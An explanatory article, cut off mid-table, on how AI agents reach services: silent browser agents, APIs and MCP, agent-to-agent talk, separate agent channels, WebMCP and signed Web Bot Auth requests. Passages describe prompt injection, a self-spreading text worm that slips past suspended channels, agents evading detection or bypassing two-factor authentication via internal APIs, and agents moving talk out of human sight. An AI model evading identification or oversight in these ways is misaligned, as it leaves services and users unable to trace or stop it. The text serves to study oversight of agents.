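# Separate communication channels for AI agents: identification, accountability and human oversight

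## How AI agents reach services and one another

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions, such as browsing, buying or sending messages, with limited step-by-step direction. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers the person typing to it, an agent also deals with third parties on that person's behalf. Most of those third parties built their websites, forms and sign-in pages for human visitors. Researchers and companies disagree about whether agents should get their own channels, identify themselves on the channels that people use, or work as if they were the customers who sent them. Another dispute concerns agents that exchange messages with each other without a person taking part.

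An agent's user is the person or organisation it acts for. A service is what the agent deals with on the user's behalf, such as a website, shop or bank. The agent operator is the company or person that runs the agent and can stop it. The operator may rent the AI model from a separate company, called the model vendor.

Agents that run errands for ordinary consumers spread quickly in autumn 2026. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, and the market-research firm Sensor Tower estimates it was downloaded 10.9 million times in about 40 days. Exame's *Muse, IA da Meta, supera 10 milhões de downloads nos EUA* (2026) notes that downloads are not the same as users; Sensor Tower put daily users at 2.5 million on 16 October. Muse worked only in the United States and Canada, and advertising drove some of its growth. Infobae's *Muse, app de IA de Meta, superó los 10 millones de descargas* (2026) reports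 an estimate that Meta spent 39% of its October advertising budget promoting it. OpenAI announced its own agents, Dots, on 29 September. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s Dots explained*, each has a cloud computer and a browser and keeps working when its user is away. Instinct, from a San Francisco startup, was still invitation-only. Libero Quotidiano's *Instinct, l'IA che ti fa da assistente personale* explains that its makers trained its model to use a phone and a computer as a person would, so that it can deal with services that have no interface for software. Its founder claims it is on pace for nearly a billion dollars in transactions a year, but has not explained how he calculated this.

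### One return, four routes

Suppose a customer tells an agent to return a pair of shoes. The agent could do this in four ways, each of which leaves the shop with a different record.

The agent can use the shop's website as the customer would. It opens a browser on its cloud computer, signs in to the customer's account, finds the order, clicks the return button, picks a reason from a menu and saves the postage label. Stripe's *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce* describes agents checking out in much the same way, by scraping the page's code and mimicking clicks. The shop receives only a correct password and a series of page requests. In Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps*, Descope, a company that sells sign-in software, says that the login looks human, nothing in the session shows that an agent took part, and if something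 goes wrong, the activity is logged under the customer's name. Descope sells a remedy, so it has reason to stress the problem, but the mechanism is hardly in doubt, because a correct password shows only that whoever entered it had it.

A silent agent is one that works like this, through an ordinary browser or customer session and without a verifiable identity. Dots sign in with saved passwords that the AI model never receives. This protects the password, but the shop still gets an ordinary login. The user sees what the agent reports and perhaps a request for approval. Meta says that Muse asks before sensitive actions, but its examples are sending an email and making a purchase, not filing a return. Any evidence that an agent filed the return is in the agent operator's records, if the operator kept them.

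The agent can instead call the shop's application programming interface, or API, if the shop has one open to outsiders. An API is a set of addresses where one program can send structured requests to another without using a web page. The agent sends an order number, an item number and a reason code, and gets back a return number and a label. To gain access, the agent presents a token, usually one that follows the OAuth standard, the system behind the screens on which people allow one app to use their account in another. The customer approves the agent's access on such a screen, and the token carries a limited scope, such as permission to read orders and file returns but not to change the payment card. This is delegation, a user's recorded grant of limited authority to an agent, and it keeps the user and the agent distinct in the records. The shop can log every call made with the token, and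 the customer can revoke the token later without changing a password.

That is a much better record than the browser leaves, but it has gaps. The agent can do only what the shop's programmers provided for, which is why the blogger Haldar, in *Fixing Auth for Personal AI Agents*, calls this kind of access a small sandbox. The token is also useless outside the shop that issued it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that an OAuth token cannot link one agent's activity across several services, or link a helper agent to the agent that created it. An API call also doesn't show that AI was involved, since ordinary software routinely makes such calls.

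Every shop's API is different, so developers have to write code for each one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, removes most of that work, because an agent can use a shop's MCP server without being programmed for that shop in advance. The server offers a list of tools, such as one for looking up an order and another for starting a return. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs it needs. The agent's software fetches the list and passes it to the model. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the server carries out the request and sends back the result. The shop gets a log of tool calls with their inputs ("start a return, order 4417, too small"), from software that was probably acting for an AI model. Whether the shop can tell which agent made a call, and for which customer, depends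 on the sign-in it requires. The user may see each call or only a closing summary, depending on how the operator designed the app.

Finally, the agent can talk to the shop's own agent. Many companies now answer customers with AI, and the customer's agent can tell it in plain sentences that the shoes are a size too small and the customer wore them once, indoors. The shop's agent might ask for a photograph and offer store credit instead of a refund, which the customer's agent has to accept or refuse. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* reports a live demonstration in which Muse connected to the agent of the lender Rocket and obtained a mortgage preapproval letter for a Rocket executive within moments. Both sides can keep a transcript, but nobody has to read it at the time, and a customer who sees only the outcome may not learn that the shop's agent offered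 a refund two messages earlier. A 2025 draft before the IETF, the body that develops the internet's core technical standards, surveys protocols for this kind of exchange alongside MCP.

Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, have developed the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, which lets a business choose whether agents complete each task through its ordinary web pages, through APIs built on standards such as MCP, or, when the task needs conversation, through its own agent. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* describes three levels of access. A guest agent could ask about the returns policy, but it would need read access to the account to find the order and write access to file the return. The customer has to grant both. Version 1.0 came out on 13 November 2026 and was switched on for all Muse users and Shopify merchants, according to Sierra's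 author page *Bret Taylor*. The page doesn't include how many returns or other tasks agents have handled this way.

### How websites have told machines from people

Websites had to deal with automated visitors such as search-engine crawlers, price scrapers and spam programs long before AI agents appeared. Websites came to rely on four tools that are still in use.

A robots.txt file is a plain text file in which a site's owner lists the parts of the site that automated visitors should stay out of. The file cannot block visitors, so compliance is up to whoever runs the visiting program. Search Engine Journal reports that the large AI companies treat the file differently. When a user asks ChatGPT or Claude to look at a page, the software that fetches it obeys robots.txt. Google, which listed a fetcher called Google-Agent in March 2026, says that fetches of this kind generally ignore the file,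 because a person asked for the page and a person's browser ignores the file too. Robots.txt also gives little guidance to agents that obey it, because it covers where a crawler may go and not what an agent may do. A shop cannot use it, for example, to permit returns up to a certain value.

The user-agent string is a line of text that travels with a web request and names the software that sent it, such as a version of Chrome or Google-Agent. "Agent" here means the visiting program, and the term is decades older than AI agents. Whoever writes the software chooses the text, and anyone can copy it, so the string doesn't prove what sent the request. A signed request carries a cryptographic signature that would let the site verify which key holder sent it.

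IP addresses, the numerical addresses from which requests arrive, already offer a partial check on an agent's identity. Google publishes the ranges that Google-Agent uses, so a site can catch an impostor who copies its user-agent string but connects from somewhere else. Without a published list, a site can only guess who is using an address, because, as Chan and colleagues note, addresses change and different people can share one. Personal agents make this problem worse. According to Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, a site could once tie a device, an address and a browser to one customer and build up trust over time, but many customers now arrive through a single agent and look identical (Biometric Update, *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*).

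A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, and a site uses the answer to guess which one is visiting. Chan and colleagues call CAPTCHAs unreliable. Even when they work, they are badly suited to agents, because a solved puzzle shows at most that a human was present at one moment. An agent can hand the puzzle to its user and then carry on alone. Sites can also monitor behaviour and flag visitors who fill in forms faster than people do, but an agent that slows down would pass that test.

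### Is it an agent, which one, and for whom?

Discussions of "identifying agents" often conflate three questions: whether a visitor is an agent, which agent it is, and whom it acts for. A CAPTCHA helps answer only the first. A user-agent string helps show which agent is visiting, but it usually gives only the product's name, and many copies of that product may be running at once. Chan and colleagues therefore propose an agent ID, a unique identifier for one running agent, which may carry further information such as certificates. A login helps show whom the agent acts for.

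A service can have one of these answers and lack the others. When a silent agent returns the shoes, the shop knows whose account it is dealing with but not that an agent is using it. Cloudflare illustrates the reverse with an imaginary human assistant, Ezra, who runs errands for four clients. Even when a shop is certain who Ezra is, it cannot prove which client authorised a disputed purchase. Nor does knowing her identity help a bank if one client uses her to guess passwords, because the bank can only ban Ezra and lock out the other three.

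PYMNTS, citing Sierra, lists a gap separate from identifying the customer: the business has no standard way to know that it is dealing with an agent, or what the customer approved.

### How much of the traffic is agents?

The best-known figure, from Cloudflare, is that bots make up 51% of internet traffic. It covers all automated visitors, and most bots are not AI agents. They include search crawlers and scrapers, which do no planning and act for no particular customer. The figure also predates the personal agents of autumn 2026. Bryan Becker, a product director at Cloudflare, said in November that he personally believes the share will reach 99% "pretty quickly". By then, Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents had more than 800 entries and was receiving about 50 new applications a week, but it lists kinds of visitor and doesn't show how much traffic each generates.

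Surveys are no more reliable as a measure of agent use. In a poll of 2,026 American adults released by the fraud-prevention firm SEON on 2 November 2026, 68% said they use an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week. That share of all American adults would be well over 150 million people, but Muse, the most successful agent that season, had a few million daily users. Many respondents were probably thinking of chatbots.

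PYMNTS's research arm found that only 23% of merchants can clearly identify AI-driven traffic. This partly explains why agents are hard to count reliably, since an agent that doesn't identify itself and goes undetected is counted as a person. It also affects every proposal discussed below, because the coverage of a channel or identification scheme is the share of all agent activity that passes through it, and nobody can calculate that share without estimating the activity outside it.

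### Two things called a separate channel

People who call for "separate channels" for agents may have either of two quite different things in mind.

One type of channel carries agent traffic to a service separately from other traffic. Chan and colleagues call this an agent channel. It can be an interface or protocol for agents, or a lower-level network feature, such as a block of IP addresses reserved for them. They also include cases where a site detects visitors who move too fast to be human and treats them differently, because this in effect separates the traffic without a new interface. In each design, the service is at one end of the channel and can log incoming traffic or block it.

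The other is an agent-only channel, a place or protocol in which agents exchange messages without people taking part. In a small version from Instinct, one user's agent can coordinate and share files with another's, according to Under30CEO's *AI Personal Assistant Startup Instinct Lands Billion-Dollar Round*. Such a channel may not involve a shop with a commercial interest in reading the log. People could read the messages afterwards if the operator stores them and the agents write in a language people understand, but neither is guaranteed.

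The two kinds of channel can overlap. When a customer's agent negotiates a refund with a shop's agent, the conversation passes through an entrance that the shop controls, and no person takes part. But an argument for one kind of channel does not support the other, because a shop learns more about agents by giving them a marked entrance, whereas everyone knows less about agents that move their conversation out of sight.

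### Where the views divide

There are four main views on these arrangements. Supporters of agent channels want services to provide channels labelled for agents and direct agents to them. Supporters of verified identity would let agents use the same channels as people but require them to prove their identity. Others regard an agent as its user's tool, much like a browser, with no obligation to identify itself separately to the service; Google's reason for ignoring robots.txt reflects this view. The fourth view, that communication between agents should stay readable by people, does not strictly compete with the other three, because it concerns what agents write to each other rather than how they reach services.

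The disagreement is about three questions. The first is whether agents, and the companies that run them, would use a separate or identified channel while the ordinary website still works. The second is whether anybody can trace an agent's action to a person who is accountable for it. The third is whether separation makes agents easier to monitor, because their traffic is all in one place, or harder, because people no longer look there.

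## The case for giving agents their own channels

Chan and colleagues make the most detailed argument for agent channels. They doubt that training alone can make agents safe, and they compare the problem to road safety, where driving lessons help but traffic lights govern every driver, including the badly taught ones. Similarly, a shop could set rules for every agent on its channel without knowing how they were trained.

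Separating different kinds of traffic is an old idea in computing. Chan and colleagues point out that payment companies isolate the systems that handle cardholder data, and some hospitals run separate networks for different kinds of medical data, so that a break-in on one doesn't expose the rest. Many Wi-Fi routers offer a guest network that lets visitors online but restricts what they can do there.

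These precedents show that separation can contain damage, but they don't address the hard part of the agent proposal, which is getting agents to use their own channel. A payment company decides where its own servers go, and a guest doesn't have the password to the main network. But a shop that opens a channel for agents still has a public website, which agents can keep using.

### What to build, and how to get agents into it

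A shop can set up a software channel, such as an MCP server, by itself. A channel built into the network could use reserved IP addresses or a separate routing system for agents' traffic. Any service could recognise agents by the reserved addresses, which Chan and colleagues suggest might also serve as agent IDs. But no single shop could create a network channel, because network operators would have to agree on which addresses to reserve and who may use them.

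The other design choice is how to bring traffic into the channel. Chan and colleagues suggest rate limits, which cap the number of requests a visitor can make in a given time. Suppose a shop allows 30 page loads a minute on its website and sets no such cap on its agent channel. An agent comparing 600 pairs of shoes would need 20 minutes on the website but perhaps only seconds on the channel. But an agent returning one pair loads only a handful of pages, so the limit gives it no reason to switch. With generous limits, anything that goes wrong on the channel can also go wrong faster.

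### What separation is supposed to achieve

Chan and colleagues list five uses for agent channels, beginning with monitoring. A service with a separate channel for agents can log their activity separately, which it cannot do when agents don't identify themselves. Economists could also use agent-only transaction data to study how large volumes of agent activity affect the wider economy.

A separate channel would also let a service suspend agents' access if they began to misbehave in large numbers, while it kept serving people. Without one, the service has to guess which customer sessions belong to agents, or shut everybody out.

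Services could also set rules that apply only to agents. Chan and colleagues mention rules on undoing unintended actions and on handling sensitive data. For instance, a shop might wait an hour before acting on an agent's order so that the customer can cancel a mistake. The same delay would only annoy a person who ordered directly.

Separate channels also reduce the attack surface, the number of places where an attacker can get in. An agent reading an ordinary web page risks prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the agent follows as an instruction. The attacker can hide this text through changes to the page that no person would notice. An interface that returns only an order number, a price and a delivery date has far fewer places to hide it. Interfaces that also return product descriptions or customer reviews may still carry injected text.

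The fifth use is to support agent IDs. A shop can't demand one from every visitor to its website, because people and ordinary software don't have them. On a channel meant for agents, it can turn away any visitor without one.

A smaller attack surface protects each agent that uses the channel, even if no other agent does. Monitoring and incident management depend much more on how many agents use the channel, because neither covers an agent that stays on the ordinary website.

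### How much coverage would stop a worm?

Chan and colleagues accept that channels would work less well if few agents used them, but they don't say how many would be enough. The following illustration, with invented numbers, gives a rough idea.

A text worm is a prompt injection that tells each agent reading it to pass the text on. Suppose each infected agent infects R others on average, and a share c of these transmissions uses the agent channel. If services notice the worm and suspend the channel, each infected agent will infect R(1 − c) others by other routes. The worm dies out only if this number is below 1, so c must exceed 1 − 1/R.

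If each infected agent would otherwise infect four others (R = 4), coverage has to be above 75% to end the outbreak. At 50%, each infected agent still infects two more. An outbreak that starts with one agent then causes 32 new infections in the fifth round instead of 1,024, so it grows more slowly but doesn't end. The threshold is higher for worms that spread faster, reaching 90% at R = 10.

This calculation assumes that suspended traffic does not move to human channels. Suppose coverage is 90% and R is 4, but a fifth of the blocked transmissions get through another way, perhaps because the agents switch to the ordinary website. Then 28% of transmissions continue: the 10% that never used the channel and the 18% that got around the block. Each infected agent infects 1.12 others, and the worm grows again. The calculation also assumes that there is one channel to suspend. In practice each service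 would run its own, so c should count only the transmissions through services that notice the worm and suspend their channels in time.

Ordinary programs, such as price scrapers, might also use a channel meant for agents. Chan and colleagues consider this a minor problem because the channel's rules would apply to those programs as well. That seems right for stopping a worm, but less so for monitoring, since an economist counting agents' purchases would also count purchases by other programs.

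Agents that write software blur the boundary further. If a customer asks an agent to watch the price of some shoes, the agent might write a short script that checks it every hour. The script does no planning and is not itself an agent, but it carries out part of an agent's task. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes agent traffic hard to separate from other software traffic. They add in a footnote that if agents come to handle much of what happens online, very little software may be unconnected to agents.

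### Websites with an entrance for agents

Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) argue in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* that researchers have put too much effort into teaching agents to use pages designed for people. A screenshot of a page leaves out whatever is inside a closed menu. The page's underlying code includes the menu, but also a lot of detail irrelevant to the task. It can run to more than a million tokens, the small units of text by which model vendors charge. By the paper's calculation, a 20-step task could cost about $40 at $2 per million tokens. That is close to a worst case, since agents often read a condensed version of the page.

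Their alternative is the Agentic Web Interface, a website interface designed for agents. It would offer the same high-level actions on every site, so agents wouldn't have to learn each site's menus. It would send only the information the task needs, such as small versions of product photos. Access rules would keep credit card details from the agent and could require the user's confirmation before the agent deletes an account. A queue would limit how many agents can use the site at once, so that they don't slow it down for people. Lù and colleagues think site owners would have a reason to build the interface, because they already bear the cost of agents loading full pages.

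MCP already does some of this, but Lù and colleagues see two differences. Each MCP server defines its own tools, so the same request for a file takes different inputs on GitHub and GitLab, two code-hosting sites. They also say that MCP doesn't track where an agent is in a task, so an agent that has fetched a list of white shoes and wants it sorted by price has to request the whole list again.

The paper deliberately offers six principles rather than a prototype. It argues that the interface should be standardised, human-centred, safe, economical with information, cheap to host and easy for developers to run. *Building the Web for Agents* (2025) later took up the argument, citing the paper in its presentation of VOIX, a framework for declaring what agents can do on a web page.

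WebMCP, a proposed browser feature, has got much further. It lets a web page offer tools to an AI agent in the browser, much as an MCP server does, but without a separate server. A shop's returns page could offer a tool that takes an order number and a reason, and the agent would call it instead of looking for the right button. According to InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* (2026), this would spare agents from reading the screen, which can be expensive, or guessing from the page's code, which is often unreliable.

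WebMCP gives agents a channel that is only partly separate. The DropTimes' *Google Details WebMCP Origin Trial for Chrome 149 With DevTools Support* explains that the tools work only in an open browser tab or an equivalent window inside an app. The agent therefore loads the same page a person would. The site can record a tool call because its own code carries it out, but if an agent clicks the button instead, there is no tool call to record. Suspending the tools would not keep agents off the page either.

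Google's Chrome team released an early preview of WebMCP on 10 February 2026, according to notes from the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group. The group urges people to comment before momentum makes the current design effectively permanent. PPC Land reports that on 19 May Google announced an origin trial, a temporary test in which websites sign up to use an unfinished browser feature with real visitors. The Chrome developers' notice, *Intent to Experiment*, schedules the trial for Chrome versions 149 to 156 and estimates a general release in version 157. Microsoft's own trial in its Edge browser expires on 17 November 2026, according to its *WebMCP* page. In August, Cloudflare previewed a way to give any website a WebMCP interface, according to *Everything we launched during Agents Week* by Jones, Samborski and Liao.

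WebMCP is not yet a web standard. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* draft has editors from Microsoft and Google, but it states that it is not on track to become a standard of the W3C, the web's main standards body. W3C (2026) minutes from 20 August show that the body's architecture reviewers had not yet responded and that the proposal still lacked support from multiple stakeholders. Firefox and Safari had not committed to it by late August, according to *WebMCP in 2026* (Tiwari, 2026), a post on an MCP testing site's blog.

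### A network of their own

A proposal before the IETF would separate agents at a lower level. *Problem Statement* (Teodor, 2026) argues that protocols such as MCP specify what agents say to each other but assume they can already connect. An agent on a laptop at home usually can't receive a connection from outside, because the router shares one public address among several devices. An agent that moves to another machine also loses its address.

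Teodor therefore asks for a virtual network on top of the internet. Each agent would have a permanent address, whichever machine it ran on, and the network would automatically connect agents behind home routers. It would encrypt all traffic by default and hide agents from strangers, so two agents could communicate only after both had agreed. In A2A, a protocol Google started for communication between agents, agents instead publish descriptions of themselves at public web addresses.

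Most of the five benefits above would not carry over to this agent-only channel. A shop, for example, wouldn't gain a marked entrance that it could watch. The draft requires an audit trail of matters such as which agents registered, which agreed to trust each other and who changed the rules, but it doesn't require a record of the messages.

The draft also has little official standing. It is one person's submission, and the April version was set to expire on 8 October 2026. Teodor counts more than thirty individual drafts on agent protocols in 2025 and 2026. The IETF held its first formal session to coordinate them in March 2026, but the session did not set up a working group, where the IETF normally develops standards.

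### A contained economy for agents

A stronger form of separation would give agents whole markets of their own, rather than a separate channel to each shop. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They don't expect it to be completely sealed, because a market that could never affect the human economy would be of no value to people. They use "permeability" to mean how much events inside and outside the sandbox can affect each other.

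Limiting permeability is meant to stop trouble from spreading. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, and Tomašev and colleagues argue that people therefore often won't be able to intervene in time and must put guardrails in place beforehand. Marginal Revolution's *Summary of a new DeepMind paper* (2025) describes a trade-off in which a fully open sandbox could spread crashes and instability to the human economy, while a fully closed one may be safer but less useful.

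If agents trade computing time for credits, a faulty pricing rule could make the credits worthless within seconds. If agents can also exchange credits for dollars without limit, their users may lose real money before anyone notices. A daily cap on exchanges would reduce permeability and contain much of the loss, but it would also stop users from quickly withdrawing what their agents had earned.

Some agents already have their own marketplace, though it isn't contained. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, examined Agentverse, a platform where agents can find, message and pay each other. It had more than 36,000 registered agents in early 2026, although registration doesn't show that an agent is active. The platform is quite permeable because agents can pay in ordinary money through Stripe or in cryptocurrency. Dey and Viradecha found that only 29 of 204 documented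 API addresses worked fully with the standard access token, that built-in governance controls were minimal, and that logs covered only a recent period and could not be searched. Developers opened this marketplace well before building the guardrails that Tomašev and colleagues have in mind.

### Do agents work better away from human web pages?

Agents have their own reason to use a separate channel if it works better than the website, and early experiments suggested that it did. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o on a benchmark called WebArena. The benchmark is built from working imitations of a code-hosting site, a map, a shop, the shop's administration pages and a forum. Agents that could only browse completed 14.8% of the tasks, those that could only call APIs completed 29.2%, and those that could do both completed 38.9%.

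One task was to count a programmer's contributions to a project. The browsing agent scrolled through a long list, ran out of its 15 steps and wrongly answered zero. The API agent needed three lines of code. But the API agent's advantage depended on the site's API. On the code-hosting site, which had 988 documented API addresses, the API agent succeeded on 43.9% of tasks and the browsing agent on 12.8%. On the shop's administration pages, the API agent did slightly worse than the browsing agent. The forum's API was so limited that the researchers added 13 functions, which raised the API agent's success there from 9.4% to 18.9%. In a sample of 100 tasks from the whole benchmark, half could not be done through APIs alone.

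Browsing has improved a great deal since then. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) built four simulated shops with 4,421 product offers and gave agents 91 tasks, from finding the cheapest graphics card to checking out. Averaged over four models, agents that used the web pages completed 57% of the tasks, taking nearly five minutes and costing 52 cents per task. Agents that used MCP completed 62%, in about a minute and for 27 cents per task. Those that used NLWeb, which lets a shop answer plain-language questions with structured data, completed 64%, in slightly less time than with MCP and for 10 cents per task.

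Some of that advantage may come from better search. The MCP and NLWeb agents could search for products by meaning, while the browsing agents had to use the shops' own search boxes. But with GPT-5, the browsing agent beat the MCP agent on vague requests (60% against 47%) and on finding the cheapest product (75% against 69%). The MCP agent did better on clearly specified searches and, more importantly for a shop, on purchases, completing 93% against the browsing agent's 67%. With the older GPT-4.1, however, the browsing agent made no mistakes on the purchasing tasks, while the MCP agent completed only 73% of them. There were just 15 purchasing tasks, so a single failure changes the score by about seven points.

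A larger comparison found no general advantage in success rate. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave agents 729 office tasks, such as updating records and ordering equipment, on three business platforms. ServiceNow, which employs the researchers, made one of the platforms. Some agents used a browser, some wrote their own code to call the platform's API, and others used ready-made MCP tools. The table gives the share of tasks completed and the average cost per task.

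| Model | Browser | Own code calling the API | Ready-made MCP tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 32.9%, $0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 39.2%, $0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 | 38.8%, $0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 | 37.1%, $0.11 |

For three of the four models, agents performed almost equally well with the browser and the API. Using the browser cost two to eight times as much, because the agent had to process long page descriptions and screenshots at each step.

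The MCP tools did worst, although they were the only one of the three options made specifically for agents. One agent that had to order an iPad found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing the order, so it filed a support ticket instead. Even with 83 narrow tools, agents on ServiceNow's platform completed less than a fifth of the tasks, but on a platform that offered seven general tools, they came much closer to the agents using the other two options. Bechard and colleagues also tried a single MCP-style tool that could call any part of the API, which removed most of the gap. They therefore attribute the poor results to the choice of tools rather than to MCP itself.

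Two of the reasons for building agent channels conflict with each other. Lù and colleagues say that an interface for agents may deliberately offer fewer actions than people have on the website, because this limits the harm an agent can do. Bechard and colleagues advise platforms to make everything a user can do available through the API. A shop that restricts agents' actions gives them a reason to return to its website whenever they need to do something else, while a shop that offers every action gives up some of the safety that was supposed to justify the channel.

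Many agents will be able to go back to the ordinary website if their channel is suspended. Bechard and colleagues recommend agents that use the API by default and a browser when the API is awkward, and Steiner and colleagues also suggest browsing as a fallback. These designs are sensible for getting a task done, but they would also let a worm's traffic move from the suspended channel to the website. The browser may even be an agent's first choice. When Bechard and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 both options on ServiceNow's platform, 82% of its actions were in the browser, although it was instructed to prefer code for work with data.

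### Has the chance passed?

Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that there might be limited time to encourage the use of agent channels. Agents then had trouble with human interfaces, so they would have had a reason to use a channel that worked better. That reason would weaken once they could use ordinary pages well.

By late 2026, the argument that agents need a separate channel because they struggle with pages made for people is much weaker. In tests by Bechard and colleagues, agents with a browser did about as well as agents with an API, and personal agents such as Instinct are designed to use the same screens as people. However, the test tasks were fairly simple and ran on private copies of the platforms, where no one had a reason to keep agents out. A real shop can make its human pages harder for agents to use. Still, services can no longer count on agents needing a separate channel simply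 because they can't manage the ordinary pages.

Cost and speed still favour an interface made for software. An operator that runs millions of errands has good reason to save a few cents or dollars on each. But that saving doesn't necessarily lead agents to a marked channel. The coding agents that Bechard and colleagues tested sent ordinary API requests, as scripts have for years. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) proposes that agents find the undocumented APIs behind websites and share them with one another. Such agents would get much of the efficiency of an agent channel without using one. Lù and colleagues note that internal APIs are meant for a site's own pages, and warn that an agent calling one directly with a powerful access key could bypass password prompts and two-factor authentication.

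Services therefore have less room to attract agents by offering something better, but they can still offer lower costs, looser rate limits and permission to do things that they block elsewhere. The tools for offering these on ordinary websites are only now arriving. WebMCP was still in trials in autumn 2026, and the first full version of Poppy, the protocol from Meta and Sierra, came out in November. Browser agents already work, which they did not when Chan and colleagues made their proposal, so the makers of WebMCP and Poppy will have to compete with them.

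## The case for shared channels with verified agent identity

If agents can already use ordinary websites, a service could ask them to prove which agent they are instead of building a separate channel for them. It would then set terms for each visitor based on that proof and the permissions the user has granted. Web Bot Auth, a method for signing web requests, and Poppy, the protocol from Meta and Sierra, both apply this idea.

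On the Personal Agent Protocol website, Poppy's makers say that today either a company blocks an agent, or the agent signs in as the customer and can do anything the customer can. Companies therefore try to detect agents, which try to avoid detection. Poppy's makers want options in between. For example, a hotel could let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the user signs in, and accept a booking only with the user's approval.

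Labels would give services much of what Chan and colleagues want from separate channels. A shop that knows which requests come from agents can log them separately, hold agents' orders for an hour, or suspend agents' access during an incident. The main benefit labels wouldn't provide is a smaller attack surface, because signing its requests doesn't protect an agent from prompt injection on an ordinary page.

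### How an agent signs a request

In Web Bot Auth, the agent operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. It publishes the public key in a directory, usually a small file at a fixed location on its website. Anyone can use the public key to check the signatures but not to forge them.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how the agent's software then arranges certain parts of a request, such as the shop's domain name, in the form set by RFC 9421, the IETF's 2024 standard for signing web messages. The software signs the resulting text with the private key. The shop finds the directory's location in the request, fetches the public key, rebuilds the text from what it received and checks the signature against it. If anyone has altered a signed part on the way, the check fails.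 The shop keeps a copy of the directory so it doesn't have to fetch it for every request.

A signed request to return a pair of shoes might look like this, with the keys and addresses shortened:

```
POST /returns HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="agent-operator.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
                 "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1795176000; expires=1795176300;
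                 keyid="NFc..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:x8Kq...:
```

The first two lines belong to any web request. They give the action, the page and the shop's domain name. Web Bot Auth adds the other three headers:

- `Signature-Agent` gives the address where the operator publishes its keys. A real request must give it as a full, secure web address.
- `Signature-Input` lists the signed parts. Here they are the domain name (`@authority`), the action (`@method`), the page (`@path`) and the operator's address, which the agent signs so that nobody can substitute another. The two times, in seconds since the start of 1970, make this signature valid for five minutes. The `keyid` is a fingerprint of the public key, so the shop knows which key in the directory to use, and the `tag` marks the signature as Web Bot Auth.
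- `Signature` contains the signature itself. The label `sig1` connects it to the other two headers, because a request can carry several signatures. An agent and the company that rents it a browser could both sign, for example.

This example is stricter than the draft, which allows an agent to sign only the shop's domain name and the operator's address. That signature would work for any page and any action on the site until it expired, and the recommended maximum is 24 hours. Someone who copied it from a carelessly kept server log could attach it to a different request to the same shop.

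Even the stricter version doesn't protect the body of the request, where the order number would normally be. To protect it, the agent has to add and sign a fingerprint of the body. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only fetch a page, and a mandatory fingerprint would stop agents from sending data as they produce it.

### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who controls a key in the operator's directory signed the parts of the request it covers. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Their protocol also has no way to authenticate the user.

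A fraudster can therefore register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. The shop would know only that it was dealing with the same party as before. That still lets the shop limit or block that party even if it changes its IP address. But the fraudster can start again under a new domain, and Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this. They designed the protocol for honest operators who want services to recognise them.

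Each shop still has to decide which operators to trust, or leave the decision to a company such as Cloudflare. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card on which operators can publish information about themselves. The card may help a shop find out whom to contact, but the information on it comes from the operator.

The signature also does not necessarily provide an agent ID. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual, because sites could use it to track that person. They prefer keys that represent a company or a role, so many running agents may share one. A signature therefore does not identify which user sent the agent, as in Cloudflare's example of Ezra and her four clients.

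Meunier and Major say that a service shouldn't infer from a missing signature that a visitor is human, automated or trying to hide. This limits what signing can do about agents that don't identify themselves, since a service can recognise the agents that sign but can't assume that every other visitor is human.

### Progress at the IETF, and who signs

Meunier (2025) announced the first two drafts to the IETF's HTTP group in May 2025. Meunier and Major later replaced them with a single document, which the IETF approved as a working-group draft on 1 September 2026. Working-group status gives it more standing than the individual submissions on agent networks described above, but it is not yet a standard, and the current version expires on 5 March 2027. The format has also changed, and some deployments still send an older form of the `Signature-Agent` header, which services may accept but new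 software must not send.

Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, and both companies have started to use the method. Cloudflare checks signatures for websites it protects. Google has said that its signing of Google-Agent's requests is experimental, so a site can't yet assume that an unsigned request under that name comes from an impostor. OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent in 2025, and Amazon offers signing in the cloud browser it rents to agent developers. These examples show that large operators can sign requests, but not what share of agent traffic is signed.

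### Delegation instead of a shared password

Since a signature doesn't show what the user agreed to, a service needs a separate record of that. OAuth, the system of limited access tokens described earlier, can provide one. Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a plumber $400. The table uses invented details to show what the bank might have on record, depending on how the agent gained access.

| Log field | Agent uses the customer's password | Agent uses delegated access |
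|---|---|---|
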